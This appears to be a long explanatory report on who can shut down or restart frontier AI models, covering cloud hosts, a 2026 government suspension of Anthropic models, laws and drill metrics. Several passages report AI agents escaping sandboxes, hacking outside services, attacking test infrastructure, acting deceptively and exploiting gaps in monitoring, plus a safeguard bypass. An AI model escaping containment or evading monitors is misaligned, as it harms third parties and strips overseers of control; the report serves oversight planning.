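A developer that shuts down a model stops only the copies it controls. Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which runs it in its own data centres. A business may build the model into a product and give it passwords to company systems, and outside testers may be using it too.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from a chip to a network connection. Whoever has technical control at the chosen level has to carry it out, and that may not be the developer. The table applies this idea to the four parties most likely to be involved in a halt.

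| Party | What it can usually switch off | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model on its own service, customers' accounts there, its own training and tests | Copies on a host's machines, unless the host has given it a control |
| Cloud host | Its own copies of the model, a customer's account, anything from one chip to a data centre | The same model on another host |
| Business using the model | Its own product, and its agents' passwords, tools and network access | The model itself |
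| Outside tester | Its own tests | Anyone else's use of the model |

These parties also know different things. The business may be the first to notice that an agent has made a strange payment, but the developer knows best what the model can do. Feldgoise and colleagues advise anyone ordering a shutdown to ask where the trouble comes from, which stop would do the least damage, who controls it, and how to check that it worked. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several companies that have never worked together may each have to act at the same time to stop it.

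Many businesses aren't ready to shut down the AI agents they use. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent. The survey came from Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products.

A model that runs on several hosts keeps running until the slowest host stops it. If three hosts each take 40 minutes on average to respond, the last one finishes after about 73 minutes on average, by the same calculation as for three approvers. A developer that can stop its own service in 35 seconds would still have to wait more than an hour for the rest.

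### What the companies told Parliament

On October 13, 2026, a House of Commons committee asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta what they would do if British intelligence or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, warned that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could halt the model's training or deployment if it controlled the model, according to TVN24's Polish report *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence.

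OpenAI and Anthropic both added that their ability to switch off a model depends on who provides it, because they don't fully control models on other companies' infrastructure. Each company's promise therefore depended on its control of the model and on evidence that convinced it. Neither report says how quickly a host would have to act on either company's request.

Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told a parliamentary committee that the institute doesn't certify models and can't stop a company from releasing one it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). AISI also depends on companies to provide the models it tests. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to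 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An outside tester can therefore lose access to models because of a foreign government's decision.

### A joint board that Microsoft didn't wait for

A contract can require two companies to agree before either releases a model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version and that the board hadn't reviewed them beforehand.

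The test was small, and nobody has reported serious harm from it. It matters because Microsoft had a working copy of the model and could use it whether or not the board had met. A joint board's approval is binding in practice only if the host's engineers can't start the model without it. For example, the host's systems could block a new model from loading until both companies have entered a code.

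The same board would have been a poor way to order a halt, because either company could have kept the model running by not responding. A contract can require both companies to approve a launch but let either one stop the model alone.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A host that runs a model under contract can delete its copy when the developer asks. But a developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download often doesn't know who has them, so it can't ask everyone to delete their copies.

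Anyone with the file of model weights and suitable computers can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot stop them by closing an account or blocking requests through a central service. They can also delete any permission check like the one Control Room uses, and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

The developer can take the model file off its website and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. This slows new downloads but leaves the existing copies. Publishing a safer version doesn't help much either, because someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. Cloud companies could refuse to run a model they know is dangerous. This would cut off many users if the model is too large for ordinary computers, but not if it is small enough to run on a laptop.

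The last reliable chance to stop a model with open weights comes before release. Authority over launches does little to speed up most halts, but for these models it is nearly all the authority there is. A developer can keep the ability to stop a model for longer by first offering it only through its own service, then publishing the weights months later if no serious fault has appeared.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

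In June 2026, the United States government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

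Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from sources on both sides. The table combines its account with Anthropic's.

| Eastern time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 11, night | Amazon shares its findings with officials | People familiar with the matter, to Axios |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success | An official, to Axios |
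| June 12, 1 p.m. | Government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order | Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| June 26 | Government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
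| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The shutdown was complete about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call and a little over four and a half hours after the written order. Nobody has published how much of that time was spent switching the models off and how much was spent arguing. Fable 5 then stayed offline for about 18 days.

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. It didn't literally require a shutdown, but Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The company later explained that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Screening users by nationality might have kept the models available to Americans, but the government may not have accepted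 that. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the goal was to take the models offline, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

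Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that the law allows this. The letter cited two rules. The first covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both rules apply only when something is exported, and a person using Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

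The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the program's source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

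These doubts didn't slow the halt. Anthropic objected but complied the same evening. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic might well win in court but could lose any chance of a settlement by suing. A government that a company depends on may be able to stop a model quickly even with weak legal authority.

#### Was the danger real?

Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

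The government disagreed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter because the law didn't require it. The government hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders can compare the other side's tests only with the government's conclusion.

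According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the problem itself. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

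thezvi considered the finding trivial but still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down at once and argued afterwards. This resembles OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which requires a pause while the evidence is unclear. The comparison supports a pause of a few hours better than one of 18 days, and OpenAI's responders at least have the alert in front of them. Anthropic said that on June 12 it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details, so it had little to investigate.

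#### How the models came back

The letter gave no public test for lifting the controls. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to prove that it had already solved the problem. According to the official quoted by Axios, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency found the changes insufficient and asked for more. The heads of several agencies then approved the changes one by one.

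Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic made four commitments to the government: early access to important new models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Anthropic presents these partly as a continuation of existing work, so it's hard to tell which ones it made in exchange for getting the models back.

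Access to the models returned in stages. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, in which he found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Restoring the model evidently took a separate step for each host.

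### Reporting deadlines and powers to halt

Most laws about AI incidents require companies to report them to the government, but a report doesn't by itself stop the AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again.

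The table keeps the two kinds of rule apart for the laws that matter most to the large developers.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Stopping or correcting the system | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice gives 2 to 15 days | European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In force |
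| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | System must have a stop function; provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall one that breaks the rules | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Officials have no power to order a halt | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Officials have no power to order a halt | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

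The "stop button" requirement in the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which are mostly defined by uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, so it doesn't automatically cover a general chatbot. The Commission can request action on the models themselves and fine a company that ignores the request. The Act sets no deadline in hours for such a request, and the Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the company. This procedure suits a dispute lasting weeks better than an out-of-control agent that must be stopped the same day.

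Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do should send a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25, 12 days after the attack ended.

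Shorter reporting deadlines might still speed up a halt indirectly. A company that must report within two days needs someone who can recognise a reportable incident on a weekend, and a prompt report can warn other companies under attack by the same agents. But the engineers who understand the incident may also be the ones trying to stop it, so the first report should be short.

### Proposed shutdown powers

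In the week of November 16, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a panel of four experts. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the panel's proposals would let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show they can shut a model down, and would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The panel also wants the state to license independent auditors. The proposals are for the legislature, which returns on December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

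Members of Congress have introduced several bills, but none had become law by mid-November. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in late July, would make developers slow, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the government's standards institute write guidance on controlling agents, but would not create a power to halt them. Representative Tom Kean introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on September 24, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

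In Britain, the committee that questioned the companies in October has since called for a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, or suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. These powers would go further than withdrawing products, and they would have covered a test like ExploitGym if OpenAI had run it in Britain. The committee also listed the lack of safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open weights, among ten weaknesses in British law.

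### Should outsiders be able to order a stop?

The main reason to give outsiders the power to stop a model is that its developer may refuse to. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 but couldn't persuade it. Internal rules also don't help when the person in charge doesn't want to stop, which may explain xAI's delay over Grok's sexualised images. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they use a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

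Perez offers some evidence that people often lack the authority to stop an AI system. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, the reason they didn't varied with the type of incident. People mostly lacked legal or institutional authority for economic, informational and social harms, and technical means for physical harms and for agents.

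So a new legal power would probably help least with the incidents that prompted most of the bills. If agents were breaking into other companies, an official who ordered a stop would still need someone who could find every copy. The figures are rough, because language models did the classifying and a stop early enough to prevent any harm would be unlikely to appear among reported harms. But the July incident fits the pattern, since no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop between July 11 and 13, when nobody outside the company knew the agents were OpenAI's.

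Vague triggers are a more practical objection. California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so during an incident an official would have to predict whether it will reach that scale. The panel's idea of acting when a company refuses is easier to apply, but the law would have to define refusal, for example as failing to stop or give written reasons within an hour.

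A broad stop also hurts people who depend on the model. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that cutting the power to a data centre, unlike cutting it to one chip, would stop other customers' work too. The June order also cut off allied countries. A second British committee cited it as evidence that Britain may not be able to count on its allies for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Anthropic's customers could at least switch to its older models, which stayed available.

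In June, officials acted faster than people who worry about them usually expect, with about a day between Amazon's report and the shutdown. If Anthropic's tests are right, the officials were also mistaken. The government had no deadline for finding out whether they were. Perez argues that a law on stopping AI systems has to settle who may stop one, what evidence they need, whose knowledge counts, and who is accountable for a wrongful stop. The executive order that President Trump signed that month settled none of these questions. Kessler nonetheless told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

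Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure for junior staff, which allows a brief stop first and requires senior approval to extend it, would suit officials fairly well. On June 12, it would have required officials to give written reasons promptly, so Anthropic would have had something specific to answer by the evening. Even a few hours' stop is expensive for a product with very many users, so the law should require officials to try the narrowest stop that would work. Perez would also require companies to maintain the ability to stop agents wherever they run, and would create emergency authority to order infrastructure suppliers to halt them. The requirement on companies addresses the technical gap he found, which a power to give orders can't.

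### What to settle in a contract

Developers, hosts and testers don't need to wait for a law. They can agree on most of this when they sign a contract:

- Each party names a person on duty at all hours, with a deputy, who can stop the model on its own systems without calling a manager.
- The host stops the model when the developer asks and discusses the reasons afterwards. The contract gives a time limit, such as 15 minutes, and the parties test it.
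- The contract lists every place where the model runs, including older copies, customised versions and automatic fallbacks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that a provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer takes steps to prevent it.
- A partner or tester who finds a serious fault sends the evidence to the developer's on-call staff at the same time as to any government. The contract says in advance which confidential details each may pass on.
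- The host can restrict the model by customer, country or feature, so that a narrow order doesn't require a complete shutdown.
- Whoever receives a government order tells the others immediately, unless the law forbids it.
- The host confirms in writing that the model has stopped, and keeps the logs that prove it.
- Testers can end their own tests at any time. If a test agent reaches someone else's computers, the tester and the developer can each cut it off, and the contract says which of them warns the victim. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026 after its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests.
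- Nobody pays a penalty for stopping the model in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.
- The contract says whose agreement the host needs before it switches the model back on.

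## Approving a restart and rehearsing the next halt

Restart authority is the right to let a halted system run again. A developer and its cloud host can specify in a contract who must agree to a restart. The developer should also decide in advance who on its own staff has this authority, because a responder who doesn't know how a pause will end has a good reason not to start one.

In the earlier example, a two-hour pause cost $200,000 and could prevent $10 million of harm, so it was worthwhile if the chance of preventable harm was above 2%. Suppose the responder still needs two hours to check the alert, but nobody knows who can approve a restart and the run stands idle for three days. The pause now costs $3.7 million and prevents no more harm than before, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 37%. A responder who expects this delay might reasonably let the run continue despite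 evidence that would have justified a two-hour pause.

Once a system has stopped, there is pressure to restart it. The people who lose most from the pause are often the ones who know the work best, so managers ask them whether it can safely resume. This pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to resume on July 7, 2026, but the company hasn't said who approved the restart.

Stopping and restarting need different voting rules. While a system is halted, waiting for a second opinion costs money but doesn't prolong the harm. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing that a repair is inadequate and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one. If they judge independently and any of them can veto the restart, they block about 94% of bad restarts, compared with 60% for a single reviewer, but also delay about 14% of good ones.

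### How OpenAI restarted after July

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. OpenAI said on August 18 that it had fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then gone through the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI said the restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity", and it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on them.

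Clearing each workload separately is slow, but it avoids the mistake of July 7, when OpenAI repaired one flaw and let the tests resume. By August 18, OpenAI had also completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the largest run restarted on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The post doesn't say who approved the restart or what result would have prevented it, so an outsider can't tell whether the largest run restarted before some smaller ones because it was better protected or because it was more valuable.

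According to the same post, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra, but the runs OpenAI had held back were for future versions of it, which can behave worse. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor.

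### The September pause

Twenty-three days after the largest run restarted, on September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had said in August that it designed its new network controls so that a single compromise wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. Engineers may not have moved this run to the new controls yet, or the controls may have had a gap.

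This pause ended on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had cut off internet access for training and then had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated when they were supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming.

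This is better evidence than OpenAI gave for the August restart, because the company looked for ways to prove itself wrong and reported finding some. According to The Tribune, OpenAI claimed only that its agents had found no route to the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a route that takes effort, or one that a monitor would notice. A route that a monitor would notice is tolerable only if somebody stops the run soon after the alert, which California says didn't happen in September.

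OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gave this account on October 23. Training had resumed 22 days earlier, so the public could not question the evidence before the restart. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had reported on a separate pilot exercise that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of its more capable internal agents' activity was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. The exercise took place earlier in the year, so it is only indirect evidence about the systems OpenAI restarted in October.

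### Anthropic's pauses

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It also briefly stopped its own tests of those models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and tools a model trains with) for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

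| What stopped | When it resumed | What was still on hold then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | One by one after the July breach | A "significant number" of workloads on August 18 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks | The largest planned run |
| OpenAI: the largest planned run | August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs |
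| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | October 1, after 11 days | Unclear |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Mostly by September 1, after several weeks | Some high-risk environments |

Both companies resumed work in stages. Anthropic seems to have left the riskiest environments until last, as a cautious restart should, but it is less clear what checks an environment had to pass before resuming. Bad network settings had let the models out in the outside evaluations, so a sensible condition for restarting those evaluations would be that someone other than the tester checks the settings before each test.

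Competition makes it harder to wait for such checks. OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic separately delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, so it shouldn't count as a longer version of Anthropic's summer pause.

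### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a written argument that a job is safe enough to run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases have a longer history in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28 during the second pause, proposes requiring this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

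The idea of separate approval for training predates the September proposal. OpenAI's first framework had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, as thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The September proposal explains in much more detail who must be convinced, and how.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of the SaferAI evaluation, describes three arguments that a safety case can make: the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), the safeguards would prevent harm even if it tried (control), or it is unlikely to try (alignment). OpenAI can hardly use the inability argument for Astra, which found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. A case for training Astra's successors therefore has to rely on containment, monitoring and evidence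 about the model's intentions.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese summary of the proposal, describes the procedure. The training team writes the safety case. A colleague then looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies such as the board's committee can also see the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

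In many reviews, nobody wants to be the person who delays a colleague's work. The dissent report addresses this by giving somebody the job of objecting. The individual vetoes follow the same logic as the three reviewers above, but here the reviewers are less independent. Two of the three lead research, and all of them may know what a delay would cost the company. Adding someone from outside the company, or at least from outside its research leadership, would make a shared mistake less likely.

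Approval can also lapse. If a problem such as a newly discovered software flaw undermines the safety case, the company must activate a plan to pause every affected run. A run must also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This fills a gap in the August rule, which still required a person to order the pause.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to write the case carefully, but it may also make them reluctant to admit that an approved case has failed. Somebody else should therefore be able to withdraw it.

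The proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so it might have missed ExploitGym, which was an evaluation. By November, OpenAI was requiring an approved safety case for every research job involving agents, which would include such a test. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

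### A restart procedure

A safety case written before a run can't explain a fault that nobody expected. After a real incident, a developer has to do the following before the work resumes:

1. Confirm the cause. It isn't enough to know how a model got out. The repair of July 5 fixed a real software flaw but did nothing about the agents' cooperation. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend experiments that remove one part of the training, or rerun the model many times from the same point, to find out where the behaviour came from.
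2. Confirm that every copy has stopped. The search should cover what the model produced as well as the model itself. If a misbehaving model wrote training data or graded another model's answers, its faults may carry over, so OpenAI's guidelines call for records that let staff trace these uses.
3. Fix the fault and check that the repair is installed. During its September tests, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users still had the old one.
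4. Test the repair. Engineers should recreate the original failure and then ask people who didn't design the fix to find another way through. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI turned the observed failures into tests, and says that improving on those tests made the model behave more safely in real use.
5. Obtain approval from someone outside the affected team. This person needs to see the evidence from the first four steps, including anything the team couldn't explain. If she doesn't answer, the system stays off and the request goes to a named deputy.
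6. Resume in stages, with a responder on duty who can stop the work again without new permission.

The first stage of a restart should be much smaller than the tens of thousands of agents that researchers launched on July 7, but large enough to reveal rare behaviour. If one agent in 1,000 tries to escape, a stage of 100 agents has less than a 10% chance of including one that does, while a stage of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Some behaviour appears only when many agents can find each other, as the July agents did on their message board, so each larger stage needs its own period of observation.

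The full procedure would be excessive for a false alarm. If two people, one from outside the team, confirm in writing that nothing unauthorised happened, the run can resume within the hour. Without this shortcut, every pause could last for days, and responders would again need much stronger evidence before stopping anything.

The last task, after the restart, is to review the response. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), Chinese guidelines for generative AI services treat recovery as one of four phases of an emergency and call on providers to assess their own response once the emergency is over. A company may still be finding out what its models did. Fortune reported in August that the July agents had hacked four other services besides Hugging Face, and by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations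 of unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Rehearsals

A developer can practise much of this before an incident. In a table-top exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. The exercise takes an afternoon and shows whether two managers each think the other has restart authority, but it doesn't test whether anyone would answer the phone at night or whether the control works.

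In a functional drill, somebody sends a real page and the responder has to stop a harmless job planted for the purpose. A live test stops something people actually use, such as one internal model for ten minutes. An unannounced live test on a Sunday morning is the most realistic version but also the most expensive, so a company might limit unannounced tests to a single ordinary run and hold company-wide tests on dates that researchers know in advance.

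ExploitGym illustrates a drawback of frequent drills. Responders who come to expect that a strange alert is a test may dismiss a real one. The simplest safeguard is to tell them it was a drill only after they have confirmed the halt, so they have no reason to ask first. Whoever plants the job should also leave the monitors and the responders' tools exactly as they are in normal work.

According to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework included "safety drills" to test how well the company's culture would withstand an emergency. It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer has published how long such drills took. The closest published results are from OpenAI's red-teaming in September, which tested whether agents could escape, and METR and Redwood's pilot, which tested how much of the agents' activity the monitors covered. OpenAI said in November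 that it now runs its escape tests continuously, with teams of its strongest models. None of these tests measures how long people take to understand an alert and act on it.

### Measuring readiness

A drill can time each of the six intervals if the organisers know exactly what they planted and when.

| Interval | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Detecting | Time from the planted violation to the first alert, and the share of violations that raise no alert |
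| Recognising | Time until the responder correctly describes what is happening |
| Escalating | Time until someone with stop authority answers, by day, at night and at weekends |
| Deciding | Time from that answer to an order, and how often an unexplained alert leads to a pause |
| Executing | Time from the order until the last planted job stops |
| Verifying | Time to find every planted copy, and the number missed |

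Some drills will have no finishing time. If nobody notices a planted violation within a day, the organisers should record the drill as "more than 24 hours" and count it as a failure. Excluding detection failures would make the average time misleadingly short. The company should also time each halt from start to finish, because the medians of the six intervals don't generally add up to the median total time.

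A report should give the slowest cases along with the median and explain what delayed them, because the median alone can obscure the drills that matter most. Suppose that in a series of 20 drills, 17 halts take about 40 minutes each and the other three take 4, 6 and 11 hours. The median is about 40 minutes, but the three slow drills account for about 65% of the total time the planted jobs were running.

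Even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company runs 20 drills and the responders stop the job in time in every one. If each drill has the same probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 20 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

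$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%$

If the responders failed about one time in seven, the company would still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 20 drills. It would need 59 successful drills in a row to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. If one of the 20 drills fails, the limit rises to about 21.6%. Similarly, Astra's record of never attacking the surrounding systems is much stronger evidence after 1,000 tests than after 20.

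A company can test its software 299 times, though paging its staff that often would exhaust them. An automatic check could start a test job, order it to stop and confirm that it had stopped, many times a day. After 1,000 successes, the limit on the failure rate for that part of the halt would be about 0.3%. The few drills that staff can manage could then focus on the work that only people do, especially recognising a problem.

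The timing of those drills also matters, because OpenAI's alerts in June and July came at weekends. If only four of the 20 drills took place at weekends, and all four succeeded, the upper limit on the weekend failure rate is still about 53%.
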